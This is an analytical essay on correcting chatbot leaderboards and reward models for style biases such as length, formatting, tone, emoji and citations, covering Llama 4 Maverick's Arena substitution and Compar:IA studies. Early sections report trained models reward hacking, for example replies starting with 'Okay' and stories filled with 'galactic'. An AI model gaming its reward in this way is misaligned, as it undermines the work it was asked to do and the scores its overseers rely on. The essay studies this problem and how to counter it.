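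Lamparth and colleagues also explain why tests on existing answers can't detect substitution. If an analyst fits a linear regression of reward on several features and subtracts the fitted contribution of length, refitting the regression on the same answers will by construction give a length coefficient of exactly zero and leave the other coefficients unchanged. But the trained model will produce a different mixture of answers, on which the length coefficient may not be zero and the others may change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the original answers can distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows each answer's true value. They recommend training or selecting models against the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with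 correctness.

Training may amplify a feature that nobody would have thought to measure. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write replies as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences, without correcting for length. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The model's reward kept rising, but its score on an outside benchmark of mental health conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In a separate experiment on creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

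Baldo and colleagues keep extending the list of penalised features during training. Every five steps, a second language model reviews 32 recent answers with their rewards, looks for bad habits that seem to earn high rewards, and adds at most one new penalty. A judge then checks every answer against the current list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5 units. The final benchmark score rose to 3.80. Replies beginning with "Okay" became more common at first, just as in ordinary training, until the list included a penalty for that opening. Some of the most common habits never disappeared, so their penalties had to stay until the end. Retraining the reward model on the habits the method found did not prevent reward hacking either.

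## Llama 4 Maverick and the later addition of tone and emoji

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, and the leaderboard placed Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score came from a different model, which Meta had not released. The blogger Simon Willison noted in a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". The leaderboard listed that version as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

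Style control then covered only length, headers, bold text and lists. With it on, the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell from 2nd to 5th, with 1307 points, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Several testers had also noticed that the downloadable model behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard.

LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and promised to add the downloadable version to the site. It also said that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd by 12 April. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* also places it behind older models such as GPT-4o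 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta did not dispute that the models were different. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes a spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, who called the experimental version "chat optimized" and said that Meta tries "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets. He said the uneven quality users were seeing came from online services that had not yet set up the models properly.

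### How much the four features explained

Style control lowered the experimental version by three places, while the released version ranked 30 places below the experimental version's raw rank. These ranks don't show that the four listed features explained about a tenth of the advantage, because, as The Decoder notes, the differences in score between neighbouring models are often marginal. The released version's 32nd place is also probably a raw rank, since the same list put older Qwen 2.5 models above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and style control has tended to raise Claude models. The fall from 1417 to 1307 points is no better a measure, because each scale has an arbitrary zero point.

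A better comparison would use the gap between the two versions. Write Δ for the experimental version's average minus the released version's. In the notation used earlier,

$$\text{raw gap} = \Delta q + \gamma\Delta z + \delta\Delta w, \qquad \text{adjusted gap} = \Delta q + (\gamma - c)\Delta z + \delta\Delta w$$

Subtracting one from the other gives cΔz, the amount the adjustment removed. If the experimental version wrote three times as much as the released one and used one standard deviation more of each Markdown feature, the adjustment would narrow the gap between them by about 85 points, using LMSYS's 2024 coefficients and the standard deviation assumed earlier. The experimental version could still lose only three places, because its closest rivals may have written long, formatted answers too.

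Even with both gaps, an analyst couldn't tell how much of the remainder came from quality and how much from style features the adjustment didn't list. Tests with known answers help a little. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the released version 15th of 101 models on Epoch's capabilities index at the time of release. The Decoder reports that another index, from Artificial Analysis, put it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point behind GPT-4o. So the released version was probably more capable than 32nd place suggests, and its plain manner may have lost it votes. But these tests cover little of what people ask a chatbot, and the experimental version may also have been better at conversation in ways that deserved votes.

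### How the two versions wrote

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared the two versions' answers. LMArena had released the experimental version's answers with their prompts, and the researchers ran the downloadable version on the same prompts. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, with the option of choosing both or neither.

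A number called strength summarises the verdicts. In this comparison, it is the share of pairs in which the experimental answer showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the released answer did. A strength of 0.97 therefore means that the experimental answer showed more of the trait in at least 97% of pairs.

| Trait of the experimental version, compared with the released one | Strength | Listed in style control? |
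|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | Yes, as length |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | Bold only |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | No |
| More actively engages with the user | 0.95 | No |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | No |
| More formal | −0.37 | No |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 | No |

The experimental version was more enthusiastic almost as consistently as it was longer, so style control left out some of the most consistent differences between the two. This doesn't show how many votes the experimental version gained from its enthusiasm. Strength measures how often one answer has more of a trait, not how much more, and a longer answer also has more room for pronouns and friendly remarks. The last row is slight evidence that the experimental version was worse in one respect, since following a requested format is usually part of a good answer.

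LMSYS could reasonably leave out enthusiasm in 2024. When Findeis and colleagues compared the same kind of trait labels with human votes on 10,000 Arena conversations from June to August 2024, structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) had the strongest links with winning. Factual correctness, examples and confident statements followed at 0.10 or 0.11, and enthusiasm was not in the top five. But these scores are also low when answers rarely differ in a trait. If most models in 2024 were about equally enthusiastic, the votes could not show how much a far more enthusiastic model would gain.

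The gain also depends on who votes. In MultiPref, a dataset of paid comparisons, Findeis and colleagues found that human annotators favoured more formal language, with strengths of 0.10 to 0.13. In PRISM, which covers controversial topics, people preferred more polite and less casual answers. The experimental Maverick's informality might have lost it votes with either group, so a coefficient for tone that is right for Chatbot Arena could be wrong elsewhere.

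### Emoji and tone as covariates

Later in April 2025, Arena published "sentiment control", which added emoji and tone to the regression. The company counted the emoji in each model's answers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the tone of the answers as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. It instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or highly encouraging, while "neutral" meant calm and factual.

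Tone classes can't enter the regression as a single count, but each can have its own coefficient. One natural form of the equation is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{j=1}^{4} c_jz_j + c_5z_5 + t_A - t_B$$

Here z₅ is the difference in emoji, and t_A and t_B are the coefficients for the tone classes of the answers from models A and B. If both answers are very positive, the tone terms cancel. If A's answer is very positive and B's is neutral, the regression attributes some of A's chance of winning to tone instead of strength.

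Arena also reported that very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 100 points, but this lead cannot all be attributed to tone, because the win rates do not control for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. If very positive answers were typically twice as long as neutral ones, the 2024 length coefficient would account for 48 of the 100 points.

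Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants the chatbot to be rude. In such cases the tone is part of doing the task well, but a single coefficient applies the same adjustment whether or not the user asked to be insulted.

Arena also ran the regression without the formatting features, using only emoji and tone, and positive tone still had a strong effect. This is weak evidence that tone matters separately from formatting, because the tone coefficients may have absorbed some of the effect of formatting, as the list coefficient absorbed some of the effect of length when LMSYS left length out. A regression with all the features is a better test.

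When the adjustment included all the style features, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose, as would be expected if voters had been favoring an expressive manner. But Arena reports the combined effect of formatting, length, tone and emoji, so these changes don't show how much tone and emoji added. Arena also acknowledges that positive answers may simply tend to be better.

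### Adding features after models have used them

Arena said in the sentiment-control post that it would soon add the method to every leaderboard category. The method probably never became part of the default ranking, since Arena's changelog lists no change to the style features up to 26 October 2026. Arena could have made the change before the log began in July 2025, but the style measurements it released that month were much the same as in 2024.

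An enthusiastic manner probably still helps a model on the default leaderboard, except to the extent that enthusiastic answers are also longer or more heavily formatted.

Some delay in adding a feature to the regression is hard to avoid. A regression can estimate the effect of emoji only from battles in which the two answers differ in emoji use, and there may be few of these until some model starts using emoji heavily. Analysts could run rewriting experiments in advance, but they would have to guess which features developers will use next.

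Because the regression uses the full record of votes, adding a covariate late still changes the ratings of models that have already gained from the feature. The publicity from their original rank is harder to take back. Suppose attention to a new model halves every month. If the leaderboard adds the covariate two months after launch, the developer has already had 75% of the publicity, compared with about 15% if the delay is one week. Developers who expected corrections that quickly would have much less reason to look for unlisted features.

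The longer list of covariates would also leave developers several ways to gain from style. It has no covariate for engaging with the user or for personal pronouns, which distinguished the experimental Maverick almost as consistently as enthusiasm did. Once an answer is classed as very positive, more enthusiasm brings no further deduction. A developer could also train a model to write answers that people find warm but Gemini classes as neutral.

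If every developer adopts the same style, regression adjustment has few differences between models to correct. Findeis and colleagues compared several generations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models over about a year and found that the three families had converged in how much they complimented the user. They don't attribute this convergence to leaderboards. Adjusting a ranking for compliments also doesn't remove them from the responses users receive.

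### Choosing among private variants

Meta may have found the experimental version's manner by testing many variants, without anyone deciding that enthusiasm would win votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private Meta variants on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10 private models on the main site between January and March. It isn't clear that the experimental Maverick scored highest among Meta's variants, but testing so many makes it easy to find a manner that voters like.

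Suppose a developer tests N variants privately and publishes only the best. The adjusted score of variant k is

$$S_k = q_k + (\gamma - c)z_k + \delta w_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where ε is luck in the votes. The highest score tends to belong to a variant that is good, warm and lucky. If the four terms vary independently and follow normal distributions, each contributes to the winner's expected lead over the average variant in proportion to its variance.

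Suppose that quality, length, warmth and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points across 27 variants. Under raw scoring, the best variant leads the average by about 40 points, 10 from each source. A perfect adjustment for length reduces the lead to about 35 points, with almost 12 each from quality, warmth and luck. Style (length and warmth) now contributes 12 points instead of 20, so the adjustment helps. But the developer now selects more strongly for warmth, because length no longer affects which variant wins.

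*The Leaderboard Illusion* used simulations to estimate the gain from private testing. Eight of its thirteen authors work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. The simulations are hard to rely on because the main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 from 10. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

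That lower figure seems to include only the gain from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance, and the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points above their average. LMArena is right that fresh votes remove this kind of gain, but they do not remove a gain from warmth, since the new voters like warmth too.

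Cohere tested two identical copies of one of its models on the real site. They scored 1069 and 1052, and as LMArena pointed out, their confidence intervals overlap. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere considered good candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is about twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version, but the scores don't show whether they preferred its content or its style.

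LMArena argued that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements". But developers can use private testing to find features that voters over-reward as efficiently as they can use it to find real improvements. Willison raised a related objection to LMArena's first reply, which stressed that the leaderboard publishes scores only for released models. He thought the reply did not address the main problem, that developers could test dozens of models and keep the losing scores private.

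Private testing also gives developers data to train on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model's win rate would rise with human voters.

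Arena has since tightened some of its rules. From September 2025, it marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after release, which addresses scores that were high by chance. Its April 2026 policy requires developers who launch a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. This rule addresses the substitution of one version of Maverick for another. Developers may still test multiple variants and release the one voters like best.

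The experimental Maverick's later results suggest that luck was not the main reason for its success. LMArena's example for its public ranking code fits a Bradley–Terry model without style covariates to the votes LMArena released in July 2025. In the printed results, the experimental version is still in the top ten with 1067 points, between Grok-3 at 1071 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1061.

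## Longer feature lists: Compar:IA and Search Arena

Arena measured tone and emoji only after a model's use of them became hard to ignore. An analyst could try to anticipate developers by measuring many more features of every answer from the start. If the list covered everything that raters reward beyond quality, the adjusted score would give developers no reason to work on style.

### Thirteen features on Compar:IA

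Compar:IA is a public arena that the French government opened in October 2024. Like Chatbot Arena, it shows visitors two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner and fitted ratings for the 116 models with at least 100 battles. Some visitors kept chatting after voting, so the analysis covers only the text each visitor had seen by the time of the vote.

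The longest list in the study has thirteen features: bold text, headers, lists, code blocks, emoji, length, three readability scores, two measures of vocabulary and two of sentence length. One of the vocabulary measures is the number of different words in a 50-word window divided by 50, averaged as the window moves through the answer. This average is nearly unrelated to length, whereas the same ratio for a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, because common words recur.

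The table shows how much the odds of winning change when a feature increases by one standard deviation. All three regressions also include the models' identities.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the four other formatting features | With all thirteen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
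| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column covers only 127,092 battles, because some answers lacked a language measurement. On those same battles, the figure for bold falls from 20.4% with the formatting features alone to 11.0% with the full list, or from 32 rating points to 18. As with LMSYS's coefficients, each new covariate accounts for part of what the regression had attributed to the features already in it.

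Vocabulary variety has a coefficient of 27 points per standard deviation, larger than those for bold or length, but Chatbot Arena doesn't adjust for it in either its four features or its sentiment control. If voters like varied wording for its own sake, a developer could train a model to use it, and adjusting for length and formatting would remove almost none of the resulting gain.

But an answer's content may also make its vocabulary more varied. A reply that names the right drug, dose and side effects uses a wider range of words than a vague one. Zilinskas and colleagues tried to check this by leaving out capitalised words, a rough way of removing names, and the figure fell only to 13.3%. They still avoid calling the measure "richness", since technical terms that suit the topic would raise it too. So analysts can't confidently treat the most rewarded of the new features as style.

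Adding features also doesn't solve the problem of fitting a single slope per feature to every battle. With all thirteen features in the regression, bold text raises the odds of winning by 15.8% when the visitor votes after one question and by only 3.1% after several. Code blocks go with more wins on coding prompts and fewer on writing prompts, and these differences nearly cancel in the overall figure. In a comparison of shorter and longer answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among the longer ones.

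Adding the eight features beyond formatting raised the share of votes that the regression classifies correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. But a preference too weak to decide most individual votes can still shift a model's average, and therefore its rank. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more from their raw ranking. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places with the formatting features alone and 48 with the full list, while GPT-5.3 rose 18 and 43 places, respectively.

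### Which ranking agrees with benchmarks?

When LMSYS introduced style control, it didn't check the new ranking against tests with known answers. Zilinskas and colleagues did this for Compar:IA. They calculated the rank correlation between each version of its ranking and the models' results on seven capability benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

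| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
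| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. A correction that removes bias would ideally raise the correlation, but these drops are weak evidence of harm. All fourteen confidence intervals for the change include zero, and the benchmarks are not independent tests because they rank many of the same models.

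The comparison also has little statistical power. For the Epoch index, the interval for the effect of formatting control runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so the data are about equally compatible with a modest improvement and a modest decline. If the interval narrows with the square root of the number of models, confirming a difference as small as the observed 0.014 would take more than 800 matched models.

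Even a clear fall in the correlation would not prove that the adjustment removed quality. The benchmarks measure whether a model can solve hard problems, but readers may also value a clear layout, which earns no marks on a mathematics test. Developers of more capable models may also put more work into formatting, in which case formatting would help predict benchmark scores even if it added nothing to the answers. On Compar:IA, models with higher raw ratings format more, with a correlation of 0.60, though the raw ratings come from the same votes.

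Compar:IA's own leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, the largest changes from this adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. This test doesn't cover those changes because neither model is among the 38 matched with the Epoch index, though many people would find the adjusted order more believable.

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared Compar:IA's rankings with LMArena's, which come from human votes too. Formatting control slightly raised agreement in all four comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.072, but again every interval includes zero. The largest increase was with LMArena's style-controlled French ranking, where some increase is unsurprising because both rankings had been corrected in a similar way. The full adjustment lowered agreement in all four comparisons.

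The study recommends that arenas publish the raw ranking beside adjusted ones and choose the list of features before they see the results. Choosing the list first matters because an analyst who can pick between five features and thirteen after seeing both rankings can move a favoured model by dozens of places. Zilinskas is affiliated with Compar:IA, so the advice comes from within a platform that already shows an adjusted ranking by default.

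Publishing both rankings is honest about the uncertainty, but it weakens the deterrent. Suppose length has a true effect of 0.3 per standard deviation, the adjustment removes exactly this amount, and readers give the two rankings equal weight. A developer who adds another standard deviation of length then gains 52 points in the raw ranking and none in the adjusted one, an average of 26. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that rankings may encourage conspicuous presentation, but they can't measure how developers respond with their data.

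### Citations on Search Arena

Models that search the web add citations to their answers, which gives voters something else to respond to. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a part of Chatbot Arena where two such models answer each question. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, visitors cast 12,652 votes on 13 models.

Answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209, or 36 points per standard deviation. This could be a preference for better-supported answers, since citations let readers check claims. To test this, Miroyan and colleagues took about 780 conversations and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each cited claim with the linked page. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

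An irrelevant citation was therefore associated with almost as large a gain in votes as a good one. This may be partly because fuller answers make more claims, which leaves more room for citations of both kinds. The sample was also small and the analysis only correlational. But voters would have had to open the links to tell the two kinds apart, and few may well have done so. On SciArena, where most of the early voters were trained researchers, irrelevant and contradictory citations had a negative coefficient instead.

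If Arena added the number of citations to its list of features, the adjustment would remove some of the reward for useless citations, but it would deduct just as much for each useful one. A covariate for irrelevant citations alone would be fairer, but someone would have to decide whether each cited page supports the claim. Miroyan and colleagues couldn't retrieve every page, and they checked only a small share of the conversations, partly because of the cost. If another model made these decisions, the adjustment would depend on that model's judgement of quality, including any errors and biases it has.

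Two versions of Perplexity's model sonar-pro, which differ in how much material they take from the web, show how an adjustment can remove a real improvement. The version that takes more won 63.9% of its battles on average, against 57.6% for the other, and its raw rating was 30 points higher. It also wrote longer answers and cited more sources. Presumably some of its lead came from the extra material, but an adjustment for length and citations subtracts whatever these features predict, including any benefit from that material.

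The full adjustment in *Search Arena* covers length, the number of citations and the kinds of site cited. With all of these in the regression, the models' scores moved closer together, especially those of Perplexity's three best models. The votes are consistent with two explanations. These models may have been about equally good and differed mainly in presentation, or the adjustment may have removed real differences in accuracy and coverage. Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and coverage may be correlated with citations.

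For one experiment in ordinary chat, the researchers avoided the problem by switching off a search model's inline citations. Arena keeps search battles off its main text leaderboard, and *RSI Arena* (2026), another voting platform that adjusts for the same four style features, does the same because answers with citations differ in style from ordinary ones. Neither measure requires estimating what a citation is worth. But with a separate leaderboard, search models are still rewarded for irrelevant citations when compared with each other.

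### Finding features automatically

The studies of Compar:IA and Search Arena both began with features that the researchers had thought of, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, derive features from the data. For each pair of answers, they convert each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four are active in any one pair.

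At that point the features are only numbers, so GPT-5 writes a short description of each one, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the resulting labels correlate significantly with the feature. They then estimate how each feature changes the chance of winning, with length held constant.

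For LMArena votes, the method identified headings, lists and bold text, which had not been specified in advance, and estimated their effect on the chance of winning at 19 percentage points. Refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering the chance of winning by 31 points, while avoiding sexual descriptions lowered it by 14. Neither of these two features is on Arena's list of four, and few people would call a refusal a matter of style.

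Another test compared the 32 features together with a reward model that can use any information in the text to predict votes. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on average across five datasets, and 93% on LMArena. The data excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. Still, on everyday questions, a short list of describable features can apparently predict votes nearly as well as current methods can.

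Many of the features that could help complete the list describe quality. On Community Alignment, a dataset in which people compare several answers to the same question, giving a direct and relevant answer raised the chance of winning by 36 points. An adjustment that included this feature would stop rewarding models for answering the question.

Some learned features also mean something other than their descriptions suggest. On the same dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the chance of winning by 34 points. In the examples, someone had asked for elegant clothes for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. The voters were probably punishing irrelevance, not concern for the environment. Subtracting the coefficient for sustainability would give back the points that models lost by raising the subject when nobody had asked about it.

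Refusals present a similar difficulty, because adjusting for them would help every model that refuses often, whether or not it had good reason to. Movva and colleagues instead reversed only the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature, where voters had mostly chosen unsafe answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50. The new ranking may well be better for a buyer who cares about safety, but it replaces the voters' preferences with the researchers' view of what voters should have preferred.

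### Does the search ever end?

The number of features depends partly on the settings. With 32 features, Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct ones in Community Alignment, and with 128 they found 72. The larger set didn't predict votes any better on average, so most of the additional features probably matter little for existing models. But a developer could still push one of them much further than any existing model does.

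Different methods also find different features. Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles that explain people's choices. Each method supplied ten features for each of five datasets. When both sets of features were in the same regression, 34 of the 50 from the new method and 21 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI were significant, so each method had found something the other missed.

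A search that finds no significant features is hard to interpret. In *UNMASK* (2026), a search for surface patterns in preference data rediscovered length and formatting on its own. But on one set of questions about following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate features was significant. The paper points out that there may have been no pattern to find, or only one that those features couldn't express.

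Automatic discovery still needs answers that differ in a feature, so Movva and colleagues separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those voters express. The method could have identified enthusiasm as a feature in votes on the experimental Maverick, but perhaps not in votes from before such a model existed.

Some features could not be included in the regression even if an analyst identified them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models may favour text that resembles the writing of particular language models, perhaps because their training data contained a lot of it. This resemblance accounted for about 1% of the variation in the order of the rewards on average, but between 4% and 16% for some models. If human voters had a similar preference, a covariate for sounding like Gemini would be very hard to separate from being Gemini, so the regression could not distinguish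 the effect of Gemini's style from its strength.

### Short lists and long lists

Developers can still raise their models' scores through any feature that a short list omits, but a longer list includes more of the features that make answers good. For example, warmth and directness might each add 0.2 to an answer's log-odds of winning, or 35 points, even though only directness helps the reader.

| Adjustment | Reward for more warmth | Reward for more directness |
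|---|---|---|
| Length only | 35 | 35 |
| Length, warmth and directness | 0 | 0 |
| Length and warmth | 0 | 35 |

The last row is the obvious answer for two features as clear as these. But the regression can't justify leaving directness out, because it treats both features as things that win votes. Someone has to decide which features are part of quality, and that is harder for vocabulary variety, refusals and citations. If the list of features grew until it explained every difference in the votes between models, all the adjusted ratings would be equal.

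Leaving directness out of the regression altogether also has a cost. If direct answers tend to be shorter, the length coefficient absorbs some of the benefit of directness, as it absorbs the effect of any omitted variable that varies with length. An analyst can avoid this by fitting all the features together and then returning the credit for those that belong to quality:

$$\text{rating}_m = \beta_m + \sum_{j \in Q} c_j\,\bar x_{mj}$$

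Q is the set of features that count as quality, and x̄ is the average amount of feature j in model m's answers relative to its rivals' answers. Features outside Q, such as length, stay in the regression, but their effects are not added back to the model's score.

This can make the correction for length more accurate. In the earlier example, better reasoning in longer answers raised the length coefficient from 0.15 to 0.25. As a result, if a model always wrote one standard deviation more than its rivals, its adjusted score was 17 points too low. If one of the features in Q measured reasoning quality perfectly, the length coefficient would fall to 0.15 and the 17-point error would disappear. A noisy measure would remove only part of the error. Perfect measures of reasoning don't exist, and if they did, a leaderboard could use them directly and would have less need for votes.

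### Extending and testing the list

A defender of adjustment can reply that a list doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Each addition can remove the largest known reward for style, leaving developers with smaller ones. Analysts can also revise the list when a new habit appears in the models' answers.

Arenas can also test a feature before adding it. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas randomly vary the formatting of answers while keeping their content the same, much as LMSYS planned to do in 2024. The same design could work for emoji, tone or irrelevant citations. It is less suitable for vocabulary variety, because it is hard to change many of the words in an answer without changing its meaning.

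*RewardExplainer* (2026) provides some evidence that discovering features and then testing them can work, at least for reward models. Its method finds features that a reward model may be overvaluing. It then retrains the model, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, on pairs in which GPT-4o has added one of these features to the worse answer. Retraining improved all three reward models' results on two tests of bias and mostly preserved their ability to recognise correct answers. The same amount of ordinary preference data helped less, so the gain didn't come simply from more training.

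This is a good argument for revising lists, though the method transfers only partly to people. A developer can retrain a reward model that favors jargon, but an arena's operators can only estimate how much voters favor it and subtract that effect, which requires enough votes for every feature on the list. Length is usually among the easiest effects to detect, yet in one stage of voting on *RSI Arena* its estimate was 0.169, with an interval that included zero (−0.036 to 0.370). A smaller arena that adjusted for thirty features would be subtracting a good deal of noise.

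Developers can use the same tools as analysts, because Movva and colleagues have published their code and the LMArena votes they analysed are public. A developer can run the method to find features that voters reward and the adjustment still omits. This is easier than the analyst's job of finding features that the adjustment should include, because the developer needs only one omitted feature and doesn't have to decide whether it is style or quality.

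## Risk adjustment in Medicare Advantage

Since 2004, the US government has used a regression with a fixed list of medical covariates to adjust its payments to private Medicare insurers, and economists have estimated in dollars how the insurers responded. Medicare is federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled. Its members can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the private insurer a fixed amount per member, and the insurer keeps whatever it doesn't spend. In 2025, 55% of eligible people were in a private plan. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, projects payments of $615 billion for 2026 in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026).

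### How the payment formula works

If the payment were the same for everyone, insurers would make money on healthy members and lose it on sick ones. They must accept anyone in their area who applies, but they can influence who applies through advertising, the doctors they include, and extras such as gym memberships.

The government's remedy is risk adjustment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, regresses the medical spending of people in traditional Medicare on their recorded characteristics. The coefficients give each person a risk score, averaging 1. The insurer receives roughly that score multiplied by a rate for the member's county.

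Before 2004, the score depended almost entirely on demographic facts such as age and sex, which explained about 1% of the variation in spending. CMS then phased in a formula with about 70 disease categories, which explained 11%. *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, *American Economic Review*, 2014) cites surveys suggesting that insurers can predict at least 20–25% of the variation. The factors behind that gap correspond to unlisted features of an answer, because the formula leaves them out even though they affect a member's cost and an insurer may know about them.

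### Cheap patients with expensive diagnoses

Brown and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example of three equally large groups. The amounts are in arbitrary units.

| | No diagnosis | Cancer in remission | Cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cost | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Insurer's cost of attracting this group | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat payment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Insurer's profit with flat payment | 2 | 0 | −7 |
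| Risk-adjusted payment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Insurer's profit with risk adjustment | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Under the flat payment, the insurer attracts people with no diagnosis. The government pays 8 for each member who would have cost it 5 in traditional Medicare, an overpayment of 3. Risk adjustment sets the payment at the average cost of people with the same diagnosis. If the insurer kept the same members, the overpayment would fall to zero, and a test of the formula on those members would show complete success. But the insurer now does better by attracting cancer patients in remission. They cost 6 and the government pays 9.5 for them, so the overpayment rises to 3.5. The insurer's profit is still lower than under the flat payment, because low-cost cancer patients are harder to find than healthy people.

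The overpayment rises only because the costs of cancer patients vary so much. If their costs were 7 and 12 rather than 6 and 13, the overpayment would fall from 3 to 2.5 instead of rising. In real data, costs vary more among members with higher risk scores. An insurer that avoided the costliest tenth of members with a score of 2 would be paid, on average, over $5,000 more than the remaining members cost. For members with a score of 5, the difference would be over $9,000.

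To test the model, Brown and colleagues used a government survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to their medical bills. Private plans did not report their costs, so the researchers looked at some 1,500 moves from traditional Medicare into a private plan and used the bills from the year before each move. Their main equation is

$$\text{spending}_i = a\,M_i + b\,(M_i \times \text{After}) + h\,\text{score}_i + \text{year effect} + \text{error}$$

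M is the share of the following year that the person spent in a private plan, and After is 1 for moves after 2003. The coefficient b measures whether people who moved became cheaper relative to people with the same risk score who stayed.

After the reform, the average risk score of movers rose by 0.106 relative to stayers, which closed about a third of the gap between them. Insurers were avoiding people with listed diagnoses less than before. A rise of that size normally goes with about $1,050 more spending per person, but movers' spending did not rise relative to stayers', and b was −$1,218. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few moves, and b has a standard error of $604.

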